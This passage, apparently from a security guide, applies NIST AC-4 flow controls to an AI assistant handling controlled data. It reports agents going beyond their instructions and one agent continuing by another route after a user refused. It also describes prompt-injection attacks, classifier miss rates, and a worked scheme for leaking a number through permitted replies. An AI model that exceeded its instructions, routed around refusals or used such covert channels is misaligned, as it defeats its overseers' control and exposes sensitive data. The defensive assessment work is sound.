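A classifier can decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a reviewer. Lan and colleagues tried this with a stronger language model as the reviewer. The share of attacks missed fell to 1% only when the classifier sent more than 91.8% of all inputs to the reviewer, and the combined system then blocked over 40% of the harmless inputs. The method depends on the classifier giving uncertain scores to the inputs it gets wrong. Prompt Guard 2 usually didn't do this, and it gave the attacks it missed an average probability of about 1% of being attacks.

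A classifier is still worth running because it filters out crude attacks with little computation and gives security staff an early sign that someone is targeting the office. But the office shouldn't name it as the mechanism that keeps CUI from leaving.

### Checking the action instead of the text

A filter can also examine what the assistant is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product that checks both tool results and actions. A probe scans each tool result for injected instructions before the assistant reads it. A classifier compares each risky action with the user's request and a list of prohibited effects, and blocks any action that fails this check.

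The classifier for actions receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results, where an attacker's text would be, and the agent's own explanations, which could make a bad action seem justified. In the logistics office, such a classifier would receive a request to compare delivery dates, followed by an attempt to mail the full stock table to an unknown address. It could detect the mismatch without the audit notice. However, it can't determine where a value came from, while the gate's record of sources provides that information.

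Anthropic's classifier runs a quick check on each action, then a slower check with written reasoning on any action the first one flags. Together, the two checks blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

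An assistant's risky actions are usually far fewer than the passages it reads, so the base rate is less of a problem. If the office's assistant tried to send 200 messages a day, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce less than one false alarm a day. But a 5.7% miss rate is too high for messages that may contain CUI, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

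### Filters in sequence

AC-4(26) to AC-4(31) concern how a system runs its filters. All six apply to transfers between security domains.

| Enhancement | Requirement | In the logistics office |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4(26) | Record filtering actions and their results | Log each email's result, with the filter's version and the rule it applied |
| AC-4(27) | Use redundant and independent filters for each data type | Check incoming text with two filters that are likely to fail on different attacks |
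| AC-4(28) | Arrange filters in a line, so that nothing can bypass them | Give the reader only text that has come through the last filter |
| AC-4(29) | Ensure that filters finish without errors and run in the right order | Hold back any text that a filter did not fully inspect |
| AC-4(30) | Run filtering in multiple processes | Keep a crash in one filter from disabling the rest |
| AC-4(31) | Keep failed content from reaching the destination | Leave a flagged email out of the context |

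For AC-4(27), NIST defines independent filters as ones that use different code and libraries and run in separate processes. That definition suits two programs that inspect image files, but two classifiers can meet it and still make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. Liu found that two separately named detectors, PIGuard and InjecGuard, gave identical scores on every input he tried. Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same attacks. The office would gain more by pairing a classifier with a different kind of filter, such as a fixed format, than with a second classifier.

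AC-4(29) is easy to overlook when the filter is a classifier. The classifiers in Liu's test have input limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and most cut off anything longer. Such a classifier would miss an audit notice at the end of a long email, yet finish normally and report nothing wrong. The application has to split long texts and confirm that the filter has inspected every part.

Anthropic's probe for tool results would not satisfy AC-4(31). When it detects a likely injection, it adds a warning to the context and still passes the suspicious text to the agent. This keeps a false alarm from stopping the user's work, but the model could still follow any injected instruction. Claude Code also lets some actions skip the action classifier, including file reads and edits within the project folder. That is reasonable for a coding tool, but AC-4(28) requires every covered transfer to go through the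 filters.

### NIST's proof on the limits of guardrails

On June 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev about the limits of AI safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that can defeat it. If that were true of all guardrails, it would also be true of the filters in AC-4.

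The proof, which Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, first set out in a preprint, extends a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev starts with a policy that blocks a set of prompts, Γ. A checker C examines a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. His main theorem holds that for any checker there is a true statement T such that:

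C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The argument follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

1. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. For some prompt x in Γ, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is therefore true.
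3. Now write a program that searches all prompts in Γ and all possible proofs. It outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement.
4. The search program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large enough n, it is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, which contradicts the statement the checker had just accepted. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, although it is true.

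A second theorem extends the claim to context windows of limited size. Vassilev also points out that real windows are too large for anyone to test every prompt that fits.

The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would block it. The theorem therefore doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". A filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that outputs it. The search in step 3 works only if the program can already identify the prompts in Γ. A system that refuses every prompt also has a finite set of rules, and no prompt can get past it.

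Vassilev's list of guardrails includes access control, approval workflows and policy engines, which are ordinary code. The proof gives no reason to doubt them. If the office's gate sends mail only to addresses on a list, and its code is correct, no email can make it send mail elsewhere.

His less formal argument is more relevant to classifiers. Language is ambiguous, and an attacker can hide a request in a poem, role-play or a picture made of keyboard characters. A finite list of patterns can't anticipate every version, which is consistent with the error rates that Liu and Lan and colleagues measured.

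According to Help Net Security's summary, Vassilev advises organizations to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails after each discovery, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is for "the cost of finding new exploits" to exceed what attackers can spend. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. AC-4(11), which lets administrators reconfigure filters, supports the guardrail updates. The proof doesn't change AC-4, and NIST's record of the journal article doesn't link the article to any control family.

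### Formats that admit few values

A filter doesn't have to recognize an attack if the permitted format is too narrow to contain one. If the outside reader may return only a date in the form 2026-12-18, ordinary code can reject everything else, including any sentence from the audit notice.

AC-4(24) and AC-4(14) support this approach. AC-4(24) requires converting incoming data into a standard internal form, which NIST describes as one of the most effective ways to stop malicious attacks and many kinds of data theft. If the office's form for an email kept only the sender, the date and the visible text, the conversion would remove scripts and hidden characters but keep the audit notice, which is valid visible text. A form with fields only for a supplier and a delivery date would remove the notice as well.

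AC-4(14) requires "fully enumerated formats" that restrict structure and content. Some of NIST's examples are too weak for text that a model will read. One is a field that admits only letters and digits, but the instruction "send the complete stock table to the auditor" needs only letters and spaces. Limits on field length are also too weak, since an instruction can be short. The office should fill in this enhancement with lists of values and numerical ranges.

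A fixed format also limits leaks, because an answer chosen from m options carries at most log₂ m bits. The table gives this limit for several formats.

| Format | Possible values | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| A date in the next 90 days | 90 | 6.5 |
| A quantity from 0 to 9,999 | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| A nine-digit number | 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 |
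| 200 characters of free text | 95²⁰⁰ | About 1,314 |

Like yes/no answers, a fixed set of replies can leak information a little at a time. Suppose the assistant may answer a supplier with one of eight standard replies, numbered 0 to 7. A sequence of ten replies can take 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 different forms, enough to represent every nine-digit number. An assistant under an attacker's influence could send 123,456,789 by writing it in base 8 and choosing replies 0, 7, 2, 6, 7, 4, 6, 4, 2 and 5, all of which would pass the format check.

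A daily limit only slows this down. At four replies a day, the attacker learns the number on the third day. The limit has to cover the whole period in which the number is sensitive, and silence has to count as a ninth option if the assistant can choose not to reply. Where the work permits, it is better to have code with no access to CUI choose the reply, because the replies then carry nothing from the supply file, however many the supplier receives.

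A format's capacity is a poor measure of harm when the danger is a false answer. Suppose the outside reader sorts each email into one of eight types: new date, new quantity, cancellation, invoice, question, complaint, no change, or unclear. A planted instruction can't add a ninth type, but it can make the reader choose "cancellation" for an order that is on its way, and the officer might then buy the same parts elsewhere. Before the office lets a format through automatically, it should consider the worst value a hostile sender could choose. If the office can't accept that value, a person has to compare the answer with the original email or another source.

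### When a person may decide

AC-4(9) requires human review of the flows an agency names, under conditions the agency sets. NIST expects agencies to define filters wherever an automated decision is possible. When full automation isn't possible, human review may replace or supplement filtering. Agencies may also require review whenever they consider it necessary.

In the logistics office, a person shouldn't have to check whether a recipient is on the contact list, because code can do it. An official with release authority is suited to judging whether a paragraph reveals too much about stock levels, which code can't determine reliably.

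The enhancement doesn't specify what the reviewer must see. A Defense Department requirement for cross-domain products, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), is more detailed. The system must show the data in its native form, as it would look in the program that created it. It must wait for the reviewer's response before acting, and it must not let the reviewer bypass other filters. Under a rule like this, an official who approves a message's text could not override the check on its recipient.

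When a model has read an email, the office should show the reviewer both the normal view and the exact text that went to the model. An attacker can write an audit notice in white letters on a white background, which the model will read but a person looking at the normal view won't see. For an outgoing message, the reviewer needs the recipient, the full text, the real address behind each link, and the CUI passages that were in the context when the model wrote the message.

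Current agent tools often show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code hidden in that file to run. The logistics office should likewise avoid a prompt that reads "Allow send mail?".

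### Approval fatigue

People also stop reading permission prompts when there are too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of these were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers did. Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

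Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and an official personally responsible for releasing CUI may well be more careful. But the office has no basis for assuming that its reviewers will catch nearly everything.

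Smaller studies found similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants reported reading consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. In the logistics office, a refusal should therefore cover the purpose of the message, so that the assistant can't reword the message and ask again.

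Standing rules let people decide once, in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who weren't software professionals. Each supervised a simulated day with 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved every action individually, some relied on automated review, and some wrote rules that assigned "allow", "ask" or "never" to each kind of consequence. The rule writers blocked fewer of the excessive actions than the other two groups, by 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points.

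Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and people approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The office's flow table has the same weakness, because several rows end with someone approving a message or a change. The office should replace "ask" with a firm rule where it can. For example, the gate can always refuse unknown addresses and always permit a fixed acknowledgement that doesn't depend on CUI.

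Fatigue also affects how the office handles classifier alarms. A reviewer who had to release or reject all 109 passages flagged each day, and who recognized real attacks only as often as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about 1.3 of the 9.5 real attacks among them. The reviewer would release the other 8.2, which the filter had already caught. Flagged passages should therefore stay in quarantine unless an officer needs one, and nobody should have to clear the whole queue.

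Reviewers may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they were evidently reading the plans. The office could ask an official to approve one complete reply to a supplier, shown with its recipient and sources, instead of each step that produced it.

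## What an assessor can test

The logistics office now relies on ordinary code, language models and human reviewers to enforce its flow policy. Before an official authorizes the system, an assessor has to determine whether this arrangement meets AC-4. A few well-chosen tests can settle some of the office's claims. Others hold only some of the time, and the assessor can estimate how often. No test can confirm the broadest claim, that untrusted text doesn't influence the model.

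### Determination statements and findings

NIST's assessment procedures are in SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), the companion to the control catalog. NIST published Revision 5 in January 2022 and issued a patch release in November 2023. Each procedure has one or more determination statements, which restate part of a control as something the assessor can find true or not.

According to *800-53a*, a set of online notes that follows the publication closely, each statement leads to one of two findings. "Satisfied" means this part of the control produces a fully acceptable result. "Other than satisfied" means the assessor found a potential anomaly that the organization may need to address. The organization's leadership, not the assessor, then decides whether to accept the resulting risk.

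Assessors can examine documents, mechanisms and activities; interview the people involved; or run tests. NIST defines a test as exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions "to compare actual with expected behavior", so the office has to specify the expected behavior before testing begins. "The gate refuses any recipient who is not on the contact list" is specific enough, but "The assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague because it doesn't specify which attacks count or how often they may succeed.

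Each method can be basic, focused or comprehensive. Comprehensive testing requires detailed knowledge of a component's internal structure, such as its source code. An assessor can test the office's gate this way, but not a hosted model whose provider keeps the weights private, even though the model is the component with the least predictable behavior.

*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (Pillitteri, 2022) describes its procedures as customizable. Assessors don't have to apply every method to every item, but they need good reasons for their choice. When NIST released the draft under the same title (2021), it wrote that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". Reading the configuration might be enough for a simple firewall, but an assessor who only read the assistant's design documents would miss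 any route around the gate that its developers had overlooked.

### The procedures for AC-4 and its enhancements

The base control has a single determination statement, under which the assessor determines whether the system enforces approved authorizations for flows within the system and between connected systems, based on the agency's defined policies. *AC*, an online copy of NIST's access controls and their assessment procedures, lists the evidence an assessor can use.

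| Method | What the procedure lists | In the logistics office |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Flow policies and procedures, architecture and design documents, configuration settings, the baseline configuration, the list of flow authorizations, audit records, security and privacy plans | The flow table, the tool policies, the system prompt, the model version and the gate's logs |
| Interview | Administrators, security and privacy staff, the staff who develop the architecture, system developers | The same people, and preferably the officers who approve messages |
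| Test | Mechanisms that implement the flow enforcement policy | Whatever the security plan names as the mechanism |

The last row gives the office a good deal of influence over its own assessment. If the security plan names the gate as the mechanism, the assessor tests the gate. If it names role tokens or the model's training, the assessor has to measure the percentage of cases in which the model follows them.

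Interviews can reveal flows missing from the documents. The assessor could ask a developer what label the application gives to text an officer pastes into a request, or find out from an administrator who is able to add an address to the contact list.

Audit records are useful only if the people whose work they cover can't alter them. NIST gives an example in its discussion of AC-5, the control on separation of duties: the people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. The developers who maintain the gate should therefore not be able to edit its log.

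The determination for an enhancement depends on the control's wording and the values the agency has filled in. The table shows how this applies to four enhancements the office might select, with a suitable test for each.

| Enhancement | What the assessor has to determine | A test in the logistics office |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4(1), attributes | Whether flow decisions use the chosen attributes of the information, its source and its destination | Submit the same message twice, changing only its label from "public" to "CUI", and compare the gate's decisions |
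| AC-4(2), processing domains | Whether protected processing domains enforce the flow policy | Try to send an email's text from the outside reader directly to the planner |
| AC-4(8), policy filters | Whether the filters govern every flow the agency named, and what happens to data after a filter failure | Submit an invalid date, then stop the filter while it is checking a valid one |
| AC-4(21), separate flows | Whether the chosen mechanisms keep the named types of information apart | Put one unique phrase in a supply file and another in an email, then search every request to the model provider for both |

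Searching for unique phrases reliably detects a request that contains both original texts. It would miss a request in which one text appears only as a summary, so the assessor should also check the labels on each request.

An assessor needs to check the blanks in an enhancement before testing the mechanism. ATO Pathways' *AC-4.21* lists three blanks for AC-4(21): the mechanisms for logical separation, the mechanisms for physical separation, and the types of information to separate. Each mechanism blank applies only if the agency has selected that kind of separation. If an office didn't fill in the types of information, its assessor would have nothing to compare the system with, even if CUI and outside email never shared a context.

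For a high-impact system, the assessor also needs the procedure for AC-4(4), on encrypted information. It lists the same kind of mechanism to test. The assessor could submit the stock table in Base64, then in an invented code, and check whether the system responds each time in the way the office chose.

### Claims that ordinary software tests can settle

Four of the office's claims concern only ordinary code:

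- The application labels every piece of text when it arrives.
- It computes the joined label of mixed text correctly.
- Every tool call passes through the gate.
- Every filter runs on all the text it should cover.

An assessor can test all four without waiting for the model to misbehave, by replacing it with a script that submits whatever calls the assessor chooses, including the worst ones. If the gate refuses the script's message to an unknown address, it will also refuse the identical call from a real model, whatever led the model to make it. Trying 300 different calls is better than repeating one call 300 times, which adds little because the same code receives the same input.

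The assessor needs to test the labels for each route into the context. The assessor can load an ordinary email, an attachment, a web page and a long supply file, then compare the application's labels with the expected ones. Every passage of the supply file in the search index should have the "CUI" label, including passages far from the banner at the top. The test set should also include an email whose header contains the word "trusted", and a stored result that the application retrieves in a later session. AC-16(3), which requires a system to maintain the association between attributes and information, is a useful basis for the stored-result test.

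The join is simple enough to test completely. The office has four labels, so there are only 16 ordered pairs, and a program can compare the result for each pair with a table worked out by hand. If a label is instead a set of permitted readers, ten people give 1,024 possible sets and about a million pairs, which a computer can still test quickly. Even if the join is correct for every pair, an error elsewhere could still cause the application to give it the wrong labels.

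To check that every call passes through the gate, the assessor should look for ways around it:

1. Try to connect to the mail server from the assistant's own process, without the gate.
2. Look for the mail server's password in the files and settings that this process can read.
3. Submit calls with small variations, such as a second recipient in the copy field, a line break inside an address, or a foreign letter that resembles a Latin one.
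4. Compare a month of entries in the mail server's log with the gate's log. Each message from the assistant should match one approved call with the same recipient and text.

Comparing logs can reveal a route that nobody thought to test, but only if something used it during that month. The assessor should therefore also review the source code and network settings.

Filters need to be tested under conditions that could make them fail. The assessor can stop a filter during a check, submit a text longer than its limit, and put a forbidden value at the very end of a text. The text should stay out of the context each time. For transfers between security domains, AC-4(32), as reproduced by FedRAMP, requires the process that moves content between filter pipelines to ensure that the content has completed filtering. An assessor can test this by giving the process a file with a missing or false filtering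 record.

A system can pass all these tests and still enforce a bad policy. If the contact list contains an attacker's address, the gate will correctly permit a message to that address. The assessor should report separately on whether the gate follows the list and on who controls the list.

### Claims that hold only at a rate

"The model respects source marks" and "the classifier catches injections" are claims about behavior that varies with the text. If either claim means "always", one failure disproves it. To make the claims useful, the office has to state a rate, the kinds of attack, and the version of the model or classifier.

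Suppose the classifier catches 82 of 100 new attacks. With 95% confidence, its detection rate on attacks of that kind is between about 73% and 88%. The office could reasonably claim a rate of at least 70%, but not 80%. The assessor also has to measure false alarms at the same threshold, since a classifier that flags everything catches every attack. The messages used to measure the rates should be different from those used to choose the threshold. Otherwise the result will be too favorable, as it may have been in Liu's comparison of fifteen classifiers.

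Human approval involves both kinds of claim. An assessor can show that the mail server never sends a message without an official's approval. Measuring how often the official notices a stock level hidden in the third paragraph takes a trial with planted mistakes. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a record showing that every message was approved is weak evidence that the official read them carefully.

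It's less clear whether a rate can ever support a finding of "satisfied". Arguably it can, since the agency defines the policy and an AC-4(8) filter may legitimately have an error rate. If the policy requires a classifier to check each email and quarantine any that scores above a threshold, the assessor can find that the system does so. But that finding doesn't show that injected instructions stay out. If the policy forbids CUI in outside mail without approval, a model that obeys 99% of the time does not enforce it.

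### What 300 clean trials show

Assessors often see a test in which no attack succeeded. Such a result limits the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. Let p be the true chance that an attack succeeds, and suppose n independent trials produce no success. The 95% upper limit on p is the value for which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

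If an assessor runs 300 trials and sees no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 trials would be clean only about 4.9% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single success in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

If each malicious email has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 independent emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is nearly 10%.

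The calculation also requires independent trials. Suppose an assessor combines 30 attack texts with 10 user requests to make 300 trials. If success depends almost entirely on the attack text, the assessor has effectively tried 30 attacks, and the upper limit is about 9.5%. Benchmarks that combine a modest number of attacker goals with many user tasks have the same problem. SPA's record of no successes in 949 attacks on AgentDojo would give a limit of about 0.3% if the trials were independent, but the true limit is probably higher.

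More seriously, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If all 300 emails contain an obvious command to ignore earlier instructions, the assessor learns almost nothing about how the system would handle an attack disguised as a well-written audit notice. The assessor also cannot sample attacks that have not been invented yet.

### NIST's hijacking evaluation and later measurements

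NIST's January 2025 evaluation of agent hijacking shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. NIST staff used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. A red team then developed new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time.

The agent was the same in both measurements. An assessor who stopped after the benchmark would have reported about one seventh of the 81% rate the red team achieved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so 81% is a poor estimate for a current model, but testing only against a list of known attacks can still understate the rate. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran adaptive tests on defenses that had looked strong against known attacks.

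NIST's staff also repeated their attacks, because an attack that fails once can succeed the next time. Average success across the attacker's tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The attacks must therefore have failed repeatedly on some tasks and succeeded easily on others. An assessor should repeat each attack several times, but use most of the available runs on different attacks and tasks.

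More recent tests on several models show why one model's result doesn't carry over to the next. In the tests by Edelman and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer malicious tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.8 when the request came from the user, but more when a tool result imitated the user. An office that switched to the newer model might see fewer harmful requests succeed in an ordinary misuse test, yet be more exposed to text planted in tool results.

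The severe test of ELBA separates the model's behavior from that of the surrounding code. When the attacker fully controlled a sub-agent's instructions, 16% to 42% of attempts succeeded without the flow checks, depending on the model, and none succeeded on any model with the checks. An assessor can use both results, but should expect only the first to change when the provider releases a new model.

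A penetration test, in which assessors imitate a particular class of attacker, is a good way to look for attacks that no benchmark contains. The notes in *800-53a* describe it less as a way to verify security features than as a way to find weaknesses and measure the effort an attacker would need. The test's scope should specify the attacker's identity, goals, resources and permitted methods. For the logistics office, the attacker could be a person who controls one supplier's email account, has 40 hours, knows how the assistant works, and wants the stock table. If the tester fails, the report should say that this attacker failed within 40 hours, and shouldn't convert the result into a probability that the system is secure.

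### Comparing runs that differ in one source

An assessor can look for a source's influence more directly by changing that source, holding everything else fixed, and comparing what the assistant does. This is a practical test of noninterference, the property that such a change does not affect a given observation or action.

The choice of the two versions matters. If the emails contain different delivery dates, the assistant should propose different dates, and a difference proves nothing bad. A better pair of emails has the same date, with the audit notice in only one of them. The assessor then counts how often the assistant tries to send mail:

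1. Fix the officer's request, the system prompt, the supply file, the tools and the model version.
2. Choose the action to count before running the test.
3. Run the assistant many times with each email, starting from a new context and the same stored records.
4. Compare the two rates.

Large effects are easy to detect, but small ones require many runs. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs needed with each version is:

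n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

| Action rate with one email | Action rate with the other | Runs needed with each email |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | About 90 |
| 50% | 60% | About 380 |
| 50% | 52% | About 9,800 |
| 50% | 51% | About 39,200 |
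| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Distinguishing a 50% rate from a 52% rate takes about 19,600 runs in total for one pair of emails, one request and one action. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If an assessor compares 20 pairs that have no real difference, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 64%. The assessor should use a stricter level for the whole set, or repeat any apparent difference with new runs.

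Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. If the office claims that an email changes the rate by less than two percentage points, it needs an equivalence test, which must rule out a change of two points or more. When the rate is near 50%, the test needs about 10,700 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim, even if the true difference is zero.

For a planner that never reads outside email, the assessor can avoid most of this arithmetic. The assessor captures the request that the application sends to the planner, changes the email in the mailbox, and captures the request again. If the two requests are identical, apart from details such as a timestamp, the email can't have influenced the plan through the prompt. One comparison is enough for each pair of emails, because the assessor is testing ordinary code rather than sampling the model's output.

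The assessor's tests should include emails that cause a reader to fail, return the wrong format or take a long time. In f-secure, for example, such a failure might reveal something about the email to the planner. Information can also reach the planner legitimately, through an officer who reads the email and then decides what to request.

### Why no test can confirm that a model is uninfluenced

Paired runs can refute the claim "The model is not influenced by untrusted text", since one clear and repeatable difference is enough, but they can't confirm it. The claim covers every possible text, request and action, as well as effects too small to detect in any practical number of runs.

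The claim is also false for the logistics assistant, because the officer wants the supplier's email to influence the delivery date. The office should replace the claim with narrower ones that name a component, an input and an action.

| Claim as stated | A claim the assessor can test |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text does not influence the model | The planner's request never contains text labeled untrusted |
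| The assistant cannot leak CUI | The mail server delivers no message with a CUI label unless an official has approved its exact text and recipient |
| The assistant ignores injected instructions | On this set of attacks, the model proposes a forbidden call in less than 2% of runs, with 95% confidence |
| Our guardrails stop prompt injection | The gate refuses every call whose recipient came from an outside email |

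A mathematical proof, such as the one by Garby and colleagues, can support a broader claim than testing can. But an assessor who relies on it has to check that the office meets its assumptions. The office must run the version of the language the proof covers, label its sources correctly and have no tool that operates outside the language.

An assessor can read a conventional program's code and identify the conditions under which it sends mail. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a language model. This difference is a reason to hold language models to this standard, even though no one can test a large conventional program on every input either. It also supports moving the important decision into code that an assessor can read, as the office's gate does.

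### Retesting after a model update

*800-53a* notes that, after the initial authorization, changes to a system may call for a new assessment focused on the controls they may have affected. A new model version is such a change. The provider of a hosted model can change the version while the office's own code stays the same, so the office should request a fixed version and notice before that version changes. If the provider offers neither, the assessor should record that any measured rate may stop applying without warning.

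The office doesn't have to repeat the tests of labels, joins and the gate when the model changes, because they use a scripted model and their results don't depend on which model the provider runs. They are still worth repeating, since they take little effort and a new model may write tool calls in a form that the application parses incorrectly. Running them automatically whenever the code, tools or model changes would also suit Revision 5, whose new format NIST designed partly to support automated tools and continuous monitoring.

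Failure rates need to be measured again when the model changes, and a small retest can easily miss a deterioration. Suppose the old model follows 0.1% of the sampled attacks and the new one follows 0.5%. A test of 300 independent attacks has a 22% chance of showing no failures on the new model, and it probably showed none on the old one, so the assessor could have two clean results even though the risk is five times as high.

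The retest should include both old and new attacks. The old ones allow a direct comparison between versions, but new ones are also needed because the provider may have trained the new model on the published set. For example, PIGuard's high score on BIPIA is misleading because its training data included many complete BIPIA inputs.

A retest is also necessary when attackers improve, even if the model stays the same. In NIST's evaluation, better attacks alone raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. For the office, a yearly assessment of the gate could be reasonable if nothing changes, but the rate at which the model follows planted instructions should be measured more often.

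### A test plan for five rows of the flow table

For the final assessment, the office can build a test copy of its system with an invented supply file and a mail server that records messages without forwarding them. The assessor uses a scripted model for most of the tests. Suppose the assessor tests five rows of the office's flow table and gets these results.

| Flow | Evidence | Pass criterion | Example result and finding |
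|---|---|---|---|
| CUI file to outside mail | The script submits the stock table copied, paraphrased, in Base64 and as a one-word answer, with and without approval; the assessor reads the mail server's log | The server delivers only messages whose exact text and recipient an official has approved | The server delivered the approved messages and no others. **Satisfied** |
| CUI file to a web address or search query | The script writes stock levels into addresses and queries; the assessor inspects network traffic and the provider's tool settings | No request leaves with an address or query that the model composed | The gate refused every request, but the provider's own search tool was still on and ran a query. **Other than satisfied** |
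| Outside text to any message | The script writes to colleagues, adds a recipient and changes a link after approval; the assessor compares a month of mail and gate logs | Every delivered message has a recipient the officer named, and text and links the officer approved | The gate kept all unapproved messages as drafts, and the logs matched. **Satisfied** |
| Outside text to a supply record | The script tries to change a quantity, another supplier's date and a date the officer has already confirmed | Only the exact date that the officer confirmed enters the record | The script changed the date after confirmation, and the system stored the new value. **Other than satisfied** |
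| Outside text to saved notes | The script tries to save copied and reworded text from an email; the assessor inspects storage and starts a new session | The application discards every such note and records the attempt | No note remained, and the log contained every attempt. **Satisfied** |

In the mail tests, delivery to the outside mailbox counts as a failure even if nobody opens the message. NIST's discussion of AC-4, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, describes flow control as operating "without regard to subsequent accesses to that information".

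The test in the third row could pass even if officers approved harmful messages without reading them. To measure their attention, the office should run a separate trial with planted mistakes and report how many the officers caught.

The assessor should also run the real model against a varied set of attacks, with the gate in place. Suppose the model proposes 21 forbidden calls in 300 runs and the gate refuses all of them. The model's failure rate is 7%, but no forbidden flow has occurred, so the result doesn't change the findings in the table. The authorizing official can use the result to judge how often the office depends on the gate and how much damage an error in the gate could cause.

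Base AC-4 has only one determination statement, so the two failures make the formal finding for the control "other than satisfied", even though the other three rows passed. The assessor's report should identify the failed rows and describe what an attacker could do as a result of each failure. The office can correct both quickly by turning off the provider's search tool and tying each confirmation to an exact date and record. If it makes these changes before the assessor completes the report, the assessor must retest the changed parts. Otherwise, the office adds the weaknesses to its plan for corrections, and the authorizing official decides whether the assistant may operate in the meantime.
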